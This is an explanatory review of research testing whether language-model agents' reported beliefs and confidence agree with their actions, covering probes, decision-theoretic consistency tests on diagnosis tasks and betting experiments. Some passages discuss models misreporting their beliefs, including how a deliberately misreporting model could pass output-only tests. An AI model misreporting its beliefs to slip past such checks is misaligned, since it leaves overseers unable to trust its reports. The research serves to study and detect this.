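# Consistency between language-model agents' stated beliefs and the actions they take

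## Beliefs, reports and actions

A language model is a neural network that continues text, using patterns learned from a very large amount of writing. It can serve as a chatbot or, with extra software, as an agent that places orders, edits files, sends messages or plays games. It can also answer questions about itself, such as how likely it thinks a diagnosis is, which of two outcomes it prefers, or what it would do if a user asked for help with a fraud. Researchers have begun to check whether these answers agree with what the system then does.

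Asking an agent why it behaves as it does is by far the easiest way to find out, but it only works if the answers are connected to the behaviour. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical agent that never asks patients follow-up questions. The agent might be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it might be treating each question as a burden on the patient. These faults need different fixes, and a developer who could trust the agent's answer to "how sure are you?" would have most of the information needed to choose between them.

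### The ordinary idea of belief

In everyday life, people both state their beliefs and act on them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines belief as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. On this account, what beliefs have in common is that people tend to act as if what they believe is true. In the encyclopedia's example, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is some in it. If she didn't want one, she would stay where she is, but she would still believe the beer was there.

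Beliefs also vary in strength, which formal work on reasoning represents on a scale from 0 (certain that the claim is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). An elicited probability is a number on this scale that a researcher gets from a language model, by asking for it or by inferring it from the model's outputs.

An action alone often doesn't reveal what a person believes, because the same action can result from different combinations of beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) traces this objection back at least to the philosopher Roderick Chisholm in 1957. In a stock example, a person who expects rain will take an umbrella only if she also thinks it will keep her dry and would rather not get wet. If a man leaves the house without an umbrella, an observer can't tell from that alone whether he expects a dry day, expects rain and enjoys walking in it,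 or expects rain and knows that the umbrella has a hole.

Watching him on many days under different forecasts would narrow down the possibilities, and the formal tests of models' beliefs build on that idea. Asking him would be quicker, if he is candid. But people also have reasons for what they say. The same entry describes a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and keeps the opinion private. So an answer is evidence about a belief only when combined with some assumption about what the speaker wants from answering.

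Philosophers dispute whether a belief is a stored representation or just a pattern of behaviour, and whether a language model could have one in either sense. Researchers can study consistency without settling these questions. They attribute a belief to a model based on some measurement, then check whether its behaviour fits.

### One channel for talk and action

A language model produces both answers and commands as text, by the same process, whereas a person talks with the mouth and picks up an umbrella with the hands. At each step of this process, the network computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), a program selects a token and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text.

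Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, give a model a small map typed out in characters, with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal, along with a line stating whether it holds the key. The model writes out some reasoning, usually called a chain of thought, and ends with LEFT, RIGHT, UP or DOWN. A program reads that word and moves a marker one cell, unless a wall is in the way. The model then gets the new map, with no record of earlier steps. The word LEFT is a move here because the program acts on it, whereas it would be ordinary conversation if a user had asked which hand most people hold a fork in.

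Commercial agents work on the same principle. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes them as typically just language models using tools in a loop, with feedback from the environment. A tool call is a block in the model's response that names a tool and supplies its inputs. Software runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text. Anthropic reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own steps, and calls a system that follows a fixed script a workflow. A looser definition is enough for comparing stated beliefs with actions, in which an agent is any language model that repeatedly observes, acts and observes the result. Some experiments have no loop and test only a single decision in a single prompt.

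A model's reports and actions are both text, so the difference between them has to lie in what follows from the text. A report is what a model outputs when someone asks what it believes, knows, prefers or will do. An action is an output that has consequences in a task, such as a bet, a move, a chosen option or a tool call. The distinction is not always clear. A bet with imaginary money has consequences only inside a story, and a model may well treat it as just another question. Economists who study people avoid this problem by paying them for accurate answers. Yamin and colleagues point out that nobody can credibly offer a model such a payment in a simulation, or safely assume what it would value.

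Preferences can likewise be stated or revealed. A stated preference is one a model endorses when asked in the abstract, for instance that privacy matters more than convenience. A revealed preference is one an observer infers from the model's choices in a concrete situation. Okcu and colleagues make this inference with inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the set of values that would make the observed moves most probable. Their version takes the agent's true position on the map as given when it fits those values. This is the umbrella problem in reverse, because inferring desires from actions requires holding beliefs fixed.

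Asking people what they believe can change what they do next. Researchers can avoid this problem with a language model by asking for its belief in one session and presenting the decision in a fresh one, which contains no trace of the first. But the model then responds to two different prompts, so a mismatch between its stated belief and its action may be due to differences in wording.

### Asking, sampling and probing

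Researchers have three main ways to find out what a model believes, and the most obvious is to ask it. The model can respond with a number from 0 to 100, a label such as "fairly confident", or a choice between answering and passing when wrong answers lose points. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) uses all three kinds of response. In its version of the last, a correct answer scores +1, a wrong one −2 and a pass 0. A model with probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2 points from answering, so it should answer whenever *p* is above two thirds. If it gives its confidence as 90% and then passes, its report and its action are inconsistent, provided it is trying to collect points, since actions depend on goals as well as beliefs.

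Another way is to ignore what the model writes about its confidence and look at how strongly it favours its answer. With multiple-choice questions this is easy, since the network has already computed a probability for each option. Free-form answers are harder, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with separate probabilities. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with this by sampling several answers to the same question, grouping the ones that mean the same thing and computing the semantic entropy,

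*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the probability of the *i*-th meaning. If every sample means the same thing, *H* is 0. Two equally likely meanings give about 0.69 (with natural logarithms), and ten give about 2.3. High entropy counts as low confidence.

The last way is to examine the network's internal state. As a model processes a text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and their pattern at a given moment is its internal state. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from that state. To build a probe for truth, they can pair questions with right and wrong answers, run the network on each pair, record the activations at the final token and train the classifier to separate the right answers from the wrong ones. The probe in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) is sigmoid(*θ* · *x*), where *x* is the list of activations,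 *θ* is a list of weights learned from the labelled examples, and the sigmoid function converts the weighted sum to a number between 0 and 1. Researchers keep the probe simple so that a correct reading is due mostly to the activations and not to the probe.

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, stress that a probe's success or failure does not show whether the model uses the information. The researcher also supplies the probe's labels, so some of what the probe has learned may come from outside the model, which makes it awkward to call the reading the model's own belief.

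The methods can disagree about the same model and the same question. Studies often treat them as interchangeable estimates of one underlying state, an assumption Ghosh and colleagues reject. Studies disagree even on whether stated confidence or token probability is the better guide, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) argues that the answer can depend on how one runs the comparison. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) suggests that stated confidence and answer probability each reflect only part of a richer internal state, which would explain some of the disagreement.

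A language model's output can disagree with a probe on the same model for several reasons, and not all of them resemble lying. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a high probability to "yes" when asked whether Sting is a police officer, while a probe favours "no". In what they call confabulation, the output is confident while the probe is unsure. Outputs and probes may also be good at different questions. Only cases where the probe is confidently right and the output confidently wrong resemble deception, a word Liu and colleagues put in quotation marks. They write that this pattern is necessary but not sufficient for a model to "believe" one thing and output another.

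### Four explanations for one mismatch

A belief-action gap is any mismatch between the belief that a researcher attributes to a model, from its report or its internal state, and its action. (Okcu and colleagues give the phrase a narrower, numerical meaning: the expected value an agent gives up by its move, compared with the best move under the belief that a probe reads from its activations.)

Quite different faults can produce the same gap between an agent's stated beliefs and its actions, so finding a gap does not identify its cause. Suppose an agent in a map game like the one above says, when asked, that it does not have the key and needs it to get through the door, but then walks away from the key and towards the door.

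| Explanation | What lies behind the answer | What lies behind the move | What would point to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not knowing | A guess that happened to be right | Another guess | Answers change when the question is reworded |
| Wanting something else | Correct information | Cells near the goal count for more than the key | Moves from many positions fit the same odd goal |
| Failing to carry knowledge into action | Correct information | The right goal, and a wrong move anyway | Information and goal both check out, and the move fits neither |
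| Misreporting | Something other than what guides the moves | A view the answer left out, such as that the door is open | Internal state or pattern of moves contradicts the answer |

The first three rows follow Okcu and colleagues, who divide an agent into a belief about the current state, preferences over outcomes, and a mechanism that turns the two into a choice. The last row comes from Yamin and colleagues, who distinguish misreporting from honest error. An agent that holds a badly wrong belief, reports it faithfully and acts on it is mistaken but consistent. A misreporting model gives probabilities that don't reflect whatever governs its decisions. This doesn't require intent to mislead, since further training might have taught the model to write distorted numbers.

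The third row, in which the model works out or states the right answer and then acts against it, is also called the knowing-doing gap. It is the most striking of the four and the hardest to establish, because an observer can always explain an apparent mistake by supposing that the agent wanted something else. A convincing example therefore needs a task whose goal is beyond doubt and some evidence that the model had adopted that goal.

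### How well people do

People are not very consistent either. In a 1934 paper, the sociologist Richard LaPiere described travelling around the United States with a Chinese couple, at a time when prejudice against Chinese people was widespread. They visited 251 hotels and restaurants, and one turned them away. Six months later LaPiere wrote to the establishments to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race". Of the 128 that replied, 118 answered no, nine were unsure and one answered yes. Another 128 that they had never visited gave almost the same answers, so the visits had probably not changed anyone's mind.

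Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, dispute the common textbook claim that this proves attitudes do not predict behaviour. If an attitude is a tendency to act in a certain way, then the travellers saw the attitude at the front desk, and LaPiere exposed the gap between that attitude and the answers on a questionnaire. Likewise, when a model's answers and actions diverge, the gap alone does not show which to believe.

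Later work measured how strongly attitudes predict behaviour. *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (Kraus, 1995) pooled 88 studies and found a mean correlation of 0.38 between attitudes and later behaviour, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (2005) covered 797 studies and found a correlation of 0.41 for behaviour of average difficulty under average social pressure. The correlation was weaker when difficulty or social pressure was higher. Attitudes therefore account for about 14% of the variation in behaviour in the first review and 17% in the second, calculated by squaring the correlations.

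Two of the conditions that raised the correlation in Kraus's data matter for designing tests of models. The correlation was higher when the attitude question and the behaviour were equally specific. They were not in LaPiere's study, where the letter asked about a whole category of people, while the clerk faced two particular guests and their companion. The correlation was also higher when behaviour was measured by self-report, perhaps partly because this compared one questionnaire answer with another. A test of a model can have the same weakness when the "action" is only a reply to a hypothetical.

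The human figures can't be used directly as a pass mark for language models. A typical attitude study measures the correlation across people, some more prejudiced or more devout than others, while a test of a language model usually puts many questions to a single system.

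## Testing a reported belief from outputs alone

Comparing a model's stated probabilities with its actions requires a standard for agreement. Yamin and colleagues take theirs from decision theory, in which beliefs and preferences together determine what an agent does. They ask whether any rational agent could hold the model's stated probabilities and make the same choices. If none could, the stated probabilities can't be the beliefs behind the choices, assuming the model is rational.

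The method uses only the text the model produces, so it works on commercial systems whose internals are private. In one session, the model reads a description of a patient and gives the probability that the patient has a certain disease. In a separate session, it reads the same description and either diagnoses the disease, rules it out or defers the decision. The researcher knows the true diagnosis, which the model never sees.

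A model can report a 30% chance that a patient has a disease and then diagnose it without contradicting itself. If a missed illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, diagnosing is the better choice whenever the probability is above 20%. Yamin and colleagues therefore assume nothing about how the model weighs these outcomes and look for patterns of choice that no weighting could explain.

### A rational agent that varies

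A textbook maximiser always takes the best action for its belief. People don't, and neither do language models, whose text comes from random sampling. The framework uses a looser ideal, the perturbed utility maximiser, which chooses how often to take each action. It weighs the expected value of a mix of actions against a penalty that depends only on the mix, and that typically makes it costly to commit entirely to one action. If the agent thinks the patient is ill with probability *b*, its mix *q*(*b*) is the *λ* that maximises

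Σₐ *λₐ* [*b* · *u*(*a*, ill) + (1 − *b*) · *u*(*a*, well)] − *C*(*λ*).

Here *λₐ* is how often the agent takes action *a*, *u*(*a*, ill) is the value to the agent of taking *a* if the patient is ill, and *C* is the penalty. *C* must be strictly convex so that each belief has exactly one best mix of actions.

The researcher never has to specify *u* or *C*, but an example shows how the definition works. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness 4 and a deferral 0.5, and *C* takes its most common form, in which the probability of each action is proportional to *e* raised to the action's expected value. At a belief of 30%, the expected costs are 0.7 for diagnosing the illness, 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring. The agent diagnoses the illness in about 35% of such patients, rules it out in 21% and defers on 43%. At a belief of 60%, it diagnoses the illness in 49%, rules it out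 in 7% and defers on 44%.

### What an action can give away

The mix depends only on the belief. When the agent has the same belief about two patients, it uses the same mix for both, and chance alone decides whether it diagnoses each one. So among patients about whom it has the same belief, those it diagnoses should be ill as often as those it doesn't. The independence condition is that, once the belief is known, the action gives no further information about the truth.

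Suppose a model reports a 30% probability of illness for each of 100 patients. In the other session it diagnoses 50 of them, of whom 20 turn out to be ill. Among the 50 it did not diagnose, 10 are ill. Since 30 of the 100 are ill, the reports are perfectly calibrated, meaning that they match how often the disease occurs. But 40% of the diagnosed patients are ill, compared with only 20% of the rest. If the model had regarded all the patients as equally likely to be ill, its choices would have been random with respect to illness, and about 15 of each 50 would have been ill. The descriptions contain information that helps distinguish the sicker patients from the healthier ones, and the model uses it when choosing whom to diagnose but not when reporting a probability.

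A model's actions can show that it knows more than it reports, without anyone looking inside it. In *do llms have beliefs*, Wilder says informally that a belief should summarise all the information an agent has about the unknown. Once the reported belief is known, the agent's actions should therefore give no further information about the unknown, which is the independence condition. Calibration can't detect whether a model knows more than it reports, because it compares the reported probabilities only with outcomes. Conversely, an agent that is mistaken but consistent meets the independence condition while being badly calibrated.

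The condition also holds when an agent's attitudes to risk are distorted. People often overweight small probabilities or weigh losses more heavily than gains, and some researchers find similar patterns in language models. As long as the distortion starts from the belief, the belief still determines the mix, and the argument still holds.

The test doesn't work if preferences depend directly on the evidence, so *u* may depend on the action and on whether the patient is ill, but not on the description. A model might mind missing heart disease more in patients over 70 and also sincerely underestimate their risk. Among patients whose risk it reported as 30%, the older ones would then be ill more often, and the model would diagnose them more often. Its actions would predict who was ill even though it had reported exactly what it believed. Allowing such preferences would also make the test pointless,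 since one could explain any choice by supposing that the model wanted that outcome for that particular patient.

A failure could mean that the model's report is incomplete or that its preferences vary from patient to patient. A report can be incomplete without any concealment, for example because the model rounds its estimates to the nearest 10% or because its number varies from one session to the next. The model's choices will then contain information that the number lacks.

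### Choices that move in one direction

The other condition concerns how choices change as the reported probability rises. For each action, let *dₐ* = *u*(*a*, ill) − *u*(*a*, well), which is how much better the action is if the patient is ill than if the patient is well. With the costs above, *d* is 1 for diagnosing, −4 for ruling out and 0 for deferring. For each reported belief *p*, let *m*(*p*) be the average of *d* over the agent's mix of actions. In the example, *m* is about −0.50 at 30% and 0.22 at 60%.

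The score of a perturbed utility maximiser can never fall as its belief rises. The proof is short. At belief *p*, the agent's own mix must be at least as good for it as the mix it would use at a higher belief *p*′, and at *p*′ the reverse must be true. Adding the two inequalities makes the penalties cancel, which leaves

(*p*′ − *p*) · (*m*(*p*′) − *m*(*p*)) ≥ 0.

Since *p*′ is larger than *p*, *m*(*p*′) can't be smaller than *m*(*p*).

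The researcher doesn't know the *d* values, because they depend on the model's preferences. Yamin and colleagues sort the reports into bins from low to high and use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to search for *d* values that make the score rise from bin to bin. If none exist, no preferences can explain the choices. When there are only two actions, a model that diagnoses 10% of patients at low reported probabilities, 60% at middle ones and 30% at high ones would fail this test.

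This condition is lenient because the *d* values can be anything. A model that diagnosed patients less often as its reported probability rose would pass, because its behavior would fit an agent that prefers to get the diagnosis wrong.

Yamin and colleagues prove that the theory allows an agent whose belief equals the report, and whose behaviour reproduces the entire observed pattern of reports, diagnoses and actions, if and only if both conditions hold (their Proposition 5). The proof constructs this agent by setting its belief equal to the report, then using a theorem of the mathematician R. Tyrrell Rockafellar to derive a penalty *C* (convex, though perhaps not strictly) from the steadily shifting choices. Independence then ensures that the actions line up with the true diagnoses as they did in the data. No other test that uses the same three pieces of information can therefore reject a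 model that actually meets both conditions. To learn more, researchers need different data, such as the same patients under different stakes.

### Four diagnosis tasks

Yamin and colleagues tried the method on four medical questions. Two use real data. One asks whether a patient has structural heart disease, based on heart records from Columbia University Medical Center, and the other asks whether a respondent to a large US health survey has diabetes or prediabetes. The other two questions, on fever and infant crying, use artificial patients. A pediatrician specified how symptoms and causes depend on each other, and the researchers generated the patients from that specification.

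The decision prompt asks whether the model can decide, and then what it would decide if it had to. Answering that it can't decide counts as deferring. The choices are hypothetical and affect no patients. The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout, all released in 2025. Each model saw 200 cases per task, with five repetitions of each case.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the independence test. The researchers estimated the conditional mutual information, which is zero when action and diagnosis are unrelated among patients with the same report, and each 95% interval lay above zero. Remapping the reported probabilities to match observed frequencies did not help, and for GPT-5 with high reasoning on heart disease the estimate rose from 0.08 to 0.33. This is unsurprising, because remapping can merge neighbouring reports into one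 value but can't add information that they lacked.

Failing the test shows little about how much a report leaves out. To measure that, Yamin and colleagues trained a random forest, a predictor that averages many decision trees, first on the report alone, then on the report and the action together. Adding the action improved prediction by about 5 to 6% on average for three of the models and by 15% for Llama. By comparison, in the example of the 100 patients, adding the action would reduce the best possible predictor's log loss (a measure of error that penalises confident mistakes) by about 4%. So the reports of three of the four models seem to omit a little. Wilder describes strong models as "pretty close (though not 100%)" to meeting such conditions.

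The models did better on monotonicity. Nine of the 16 combinations were strictly monotone, one violated the condition and the others fell in between. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, the first version of the paper, compared the actions two at a time. In that test, choices between diagnosing and ruling out almost always shifted the right way, and most violations involved deferring. GPT-5 with high reasoning had no violations. The revised test drops the older test's assumption that the option to defer does not change the balance between the other two actions.

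*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up using the same tasks and models, provides a more direct sign that models' choices don't follow their reported probabilities. It adds the model's own reported probability to the decision prompt. If that probability had already been guiding the choice, repeating it should have made little difference, but the models became more decisive and deferred less. GPT-5 with high reasoning went from making the choice that best fitted its reported beliefs and inferred preferences in 75% of cases to doing so in 100%. Including the probability also hints to the model that it should base its decision on it, so the result doesn't prove that the model had been ignoring its belief. But it does suggest that, without this addition to the prompt, the model doesn't work out a probability and then apply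 a rule to it.

### When the two measures disagree

The paper's first version used a predictor to infer the model's action from its report, with and without the true diagnosis. It gives results for each model and task separately, and some are hard to reconcile.

| Task and model | Estimated dependence | Gain in prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infant crying, Llama-4 Scout | 0.42 | 0.6% |
| Fever, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.21 | 22.8% |
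| Infant crying, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.17 | 0.9% |
| Heart disease, GPT-5 minimal | 0.15 | 16.4% |
| Diabetes, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | −2.4% |

The two measures in the top row can't both be right. With three possible actions, uncertainty about the model's choice is at most log 3, or about 1.10 nats. If the diagnosis carried 0.42 nats of information about the action, an ideal predictor would reduce its error by at least 38%. The actual predictor reduced it by less than 1%. The dependence estimate is more likely to be wrong, because although a predictor can miss complicated patterns, this one had only two inputs.

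There is good reason to distrust this estimate. The estimator finds each case's three nearest neighbours in the data and checks whether action and diagnosis cluster together, so it treats exact or near duplicates as very tight clusters. The experiment has two sources of duplicates. Each patient appears five times with the same diagnosis, often with a similar report and the same action. The researchers also calculated their intervals by bootstrapping, which draws new samples from the data with replacement, so some cases appear more than once.

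Holmes and Nemenman (2019), in *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data with error bars*, show how much bootstrapping can inflate an estimate of mutual information. They generated pairs of numbers whose true mutual information was 0.32 bits. Estimates from 20 fresh samples of 200 points averaged 0.32, but estimates from bootstrap resamples of a single sample averaged 1.32. They used one nearest neighbour. *A robust estimator of mutual information for deep learning interpretability* (2022) repeats the comparison with three, the number used in the clinical test, and also finds an average that is off by a factor of four. Both examples are simpler than the clinical data, with no reported probability to hold fixed, so the error in the clinical data may be a different size.

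The usual remedy is a permutation test. Runge (2017) developed one in *Conditional independence testing based on a nearest-neighbor estimator of conditional mutual information* because no theory describes how the estimator behaves in finite samples. In the clinical setting, a researcher would repeatedly shuffle the actions among patients with nearly equal reports, recompute the estimate each time, and count how often it was at least as high as the estimate from the real data. With five repetitions per patient, the researcher would have to move all five together. The survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) describes permutation as the standard way to judge significance for this kind of estimator.

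No method avoids this difficulty entirely. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) describes a 2020 theorem by Shah and Peters that a test that keeps its false alarm rate below a set level for every continuous distribution can't detect real dependence more often than that level. Any useful test therefore needs an assumption, in this case that patients for whom the agent reports 0.30 and 0.32 are nearly alike.

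The unanimous failure of the independence test is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, and the prediction gains deserve more weight, though they also need careful interpretation. In the revised version, the researchers put all five repetitions of each patient in either the training data or the test data, so that the predictor couldn't score well by recognising a patient.

The first version also gave the predictor the full patient description, to try to rule out preferences that depend on the evidence. Gains usually shrank, and for Llama on diabetes they fell from 12.3% to nothing, which fits a model that treats some kinds of patient differently at the same reported probability. Gains remained statistically significant in 12 of 16 combinations. These leftover gains more likely reflect a predictor that used the description imperfectly than inconsistency that the context doesn't explain,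 which is how Yamin and colleagues count them. The description is all the model sees of the patient, so a predictor that used it perfectly would learn nothing about the model's action from the true diagnosis.

### What a pass leaves open

Yamin and colleagues present the conditions as a way to refute a reported belief, and say that passing can't prove the report is the model's true belief. A model can trivially meet the independence condition by reporting random probabilities and taking random actions, since neither depends on the patient. A model that always defers also meets it, whatever it reports. This matters in practice because, in some settings in the follow-up, the models almost always deferred.

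A model that deliberately misreports its beliefs can also pass a test based only on outputs. Suppose a model considers missed illnesses and false alarms equally bad, diagnoses patients whenever it believes the risk is above 50%, and halves every probability before reporting it. Whenever it reports the same probability for two patients, it also believes their risk is the same, so its action adds no information beyond the report. It also still diagnoses more often when it reports a higher risk. To an observer, it looks like an honest agent that diagnoses above 25% because it considers a missed illness three times as bad as a false alarm.

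Checking the reports against outcomes would show that they were too low but not why, since a model that sincerely underestimated the risk would produce the same data. The independence condition can expose a model that leaves information out of its report but still uses it to choose. If the model instead chose as if its false report were true, its report and actions would agree perfectly, and the test would miss the omission.

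### The same patient under different stakes

A rational agent's belief about a patient shouldn't depend on the stakes of the decision. If it puts the risk at 30% when mistakes have minor consequences, it should still put it at 30% when they have serious ones, even though it may act differently. Economists sometimes call this prize independence. The independence and monotonicity conditions can't test it, because they apply to one decision task at a time.

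Yamin and colleagues asked for the probabilities again, this time telling the model that squared error would determine its score. They then compared the change with the ordinary variation between repetitions of the original question. For GPT-5 at both reasoning levels and for DeepSeek-R1, the reports moved by 0.07 to 0.11, about as much as they varied between repetitions. Llama's moved by 0.22 on average, more than twice its normal variation. An instruction to use proper Bayesian reasoning, which changes the method but not the stakes, moved every model's reports more than the scoring rule did. People aren't reliable here either. In a 2022 experiment that the paper cites, over half of the subjects failed a test of prize independence.

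A scoring rule is a fairly mild change of stakes. In the follow-up, Yamin and colleagues put the costs of a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral into the prompt that asks for the probability. Llama's reports again moved by 0.22, and DeepSeek-R1's by 0.16. For three of the four models, reports obtained this way also explained the model's choices less well. With DeepSeek-R1, the extra predictive value of the true diagnosis grew by about 11 percentage points. Llama's reports explained its choices slightly better. The stated costs apparently influenced the reported probability, as they might for a doctor who says "probably" more readily when the disease is dangerous.

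In the opposite failure, a model's belief correctly stays the same when the stakes change, but its actions don't change either. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 and let models abstain. Neither the models' confidence nor their decisions to answer changed significantly. If a right answer earned one point and abstaining earned nothing, it would be worth answering at a confidence of about 9% under the smallest penalty, but only above 99% under the largest. The independence and monotonicity conditions would not flag this behaviour because they assume nothing about preferences, and an agent that ignores the stated penalty may still be consistently pursuing something else. When a prompt states the payoffs, a researcher can reasonably judge the model's decisions against them.

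*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests reported beliefs by instructing models to act when a probability exceeds a given threshold, then inferring from their choices the threshold they seem to use. A single underlying degree of belief about each unknown explained the choices across differently worded versions of a task, even for weaker models. But the inferred thresholds didn't always match the instructed ones. The paper concludes that stated probabilities indicate the direction of a model's belief, but that the model doesn't necessarily act by reproducing the same number internally and applying the instructed rule to it.

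### Probabilities that don't add up

Reported probabilities can also contradict each other. If a model reports a patient's risk as 30% overall, but as 60% if the patient smokes and 20% otherwise, and reports a 50% chance that the patient smokes, the last three numbers imply an overall risk of 40%. This is because the overall probability must equal the weighted average of the conditional ones (the law of iterated expectation).

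In the first version of their paper, Yamin and colleagues ran this check on the same four tasks, asking the models for each number separately. As a baseline, they used random forests trained on the true probabilities. The forests' estimates do not add up exactly either, but the language models' estimates were usually much further off. No language model was consistently better than the others, and models that did well on the decision tests did not reliably do well here.

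Whether an agent acts on its stated probabilities has little to do with whether those probabilities are consistent with each other. An agent could act sensibly on each of its probabilities even if the probabilities contradict each other. The definition of a perturbed utility maximiser allows this because it uses only one belief at a time. A model could also report a fully consistent set of probabilities and then ignore all of them when choosing.

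## Reported probabilities compared with bets

A bet has explicit payoffs, which makes it convenient to compare with a reported probability. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of reading beliefs from bets to the twentieth-century probability theorists Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. On this view, someone who will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains believes the probability of rain is 0.6. Yamin and colleagues had to allow their models almost any preferences, but an experimenter who states both the payoffs and the goal can work out which bet a reported probability calls for and check whether the model places it.

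*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) compares the probabilities that seven models reported with the bets they made. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper uses 366 questions from Metaculus, a website that pools the public's forecasts, and all of them opened after the models' training data ended. One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027.

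The researchers obtained each model's probability in two ways. In one, the model analysed the question and ended with a number between 0 and 1. In the other, it answered only T or F, and they compared the probabilities it assigned to the two letters. In a separate prompt, they then gave the model $100 and a market probability and told it to bet on Yes or No. They tested this prompt with a linear goal, under which every dollar is worth the same, and a logarithmic goal, under which halving your money is as bad as doubling it is good.

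### The bet that a probability calls for

Suppose the market probability for the revenue question is *q* = 0.454 and the model's estimate is *p* = 0.554, as in the prompt's worked example. A contract that pays a dollar if the answer is Yes costs 45.4 cents, so each dollar staked on Yes has an expected profit of *p*/*q* − 1, or about 22 cents. A bettor with the linear goal should therefore stake all $100.

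A bettor with the logarithmic goal should hold some back. If it stakes a fraction *f* of its money on Yes, it ends with 1 − *f* + *f*/*q* times its starting capital if it wins and 1 − *f* times if it loses. It should choose the *f* that maximises

*p* · log(1 − *f* + *f*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) · log(1 − *f*).

Setting the derivative to zero gives *f* = (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*), a rule called the Kelly criterion. Here that is 0.100/0.546, or 18.3%, so the best bet is $18.30 on Yes. If *p* is below *q*, the model should instead bet a fraction (*q* − *p*)/*q* on No. A model that had reported 30% should put about $34 on No.

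Under the logarithmic goal, most of the models placed bets that were further, on average, from the best bets for their own reported probabilities than not betting would have been. This partly reflects the size of the bets. For example, a model that reports a probability of 55.4% and stakes $50 on Yes has picked the right side, but its bet is $31.70 from the best bet, whereas staking nothing would be only $18.30 away.

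The side a model bets on is a fairer test, because the consistent choice depends only on whether the model's reported probability is above or below the market's. Across both goals and both ways of measuring the probability, no model chose the side its own probability favoured in more than 79% of its bets. Pal and colleagues report that many strong models, including the GPT models, bet against their own probabilities more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

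Still, each model's choices of side under the two goals correlated at around 85 to 90%, so something stable other than its reported probability was determining its bets.

A model might also bet badly because it can't do the arithmetic. Pal and colleagues tested this by offering bets on a fair coin, with the market probability of heads at 25% or 75%. GPT-4o and both Gemini models placed the best bet every time. GPT-4o mini and Mistral always picked the right side, but their bets were $8 to $21 off the best amount under the logarithmic goal. Llama picked the right side but sized its bets badly, and Gemma picked the wrong side in two of the four cases. So poor arithmetic can't explain the result for the stronger models, though it may explain a good part of Gemma's.

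### What changes when the model sees the price

The coin check doesn't address a larger problem, which is that the model sees the market's probability before it bets but not before it reports its own. The judgment of at least 100 forecasters is good evidence about a revenue forecast, so a sensible bettor would take it into account. The price of a coin bet provides no such evidence, since everyone knows the chance of heads.

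The betting prompt tells the model to estimate the true probability and then compare it with the market's, so the model may form a new estimate after seeing the price. Pal and colleagues don't describe asking for the probability again at that point, so the belief behind the bet may not be the one they measured. They write that they stressed to the model that the market was fair and that the model should bet in line with its beliefs, but the prompt they print calls the market "inefficient" and warns that it may not reflect the true odds. This wording is their only safeguard, and while it might discourage a model from deferring to the price, it can't rule that out.

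Deference to the market could account for much of the error in bet size. If a model reports 70%, the market is at 45.4%, and the model moves halfway, to 57.7%, it should cut its stake from about $45 to $22.50. It should still bet on Yes, because moving only part of the way towards the market's probability leaves its estimate on the same side of it. Deference alone therefore can't explain a bet on the wrong side.

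A model can bet against the probability it reported earlier because it has made a fresh estimate. In the clinical tests by Yamin and colleagues, most models' probabilities for the same patient varied by roughly 0.1 between repetitions, with no price involved. A model that reports 50% in one session could easily estimate 42% in the next. With the market at 45.4%, it would switch sides while still acting on its beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* measures this effect directly. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each wrote several separate lines of reasoning about the same case and gave a probability several times after each one. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the lines of reasoning.

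Random variation should produce mismatches in at most half of all bets, so it can't easily explain the models that had more than that. One possible explanation is the worked example in the printed prompt, which shows only a bet on Yes. A model inclined to copy it would bet on Yes under both goals, whatever it believed, so its bets would look stable but inconsistent with its beliefs.

The T-or-F measurement may also explain some of the inconsistency, since it leaves the model no room to reason, while the betting prompt does allow reasoning. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) finds that stated confidence averages 25 to 60 percentage points above the confidence implied by token probabilities on the same questions. If the market is at 20% and a model's stated probability is 35% but its token probability is 2%, no bet can agree with both. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that some of the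 inconsistencies may come from how they extracted confidence.

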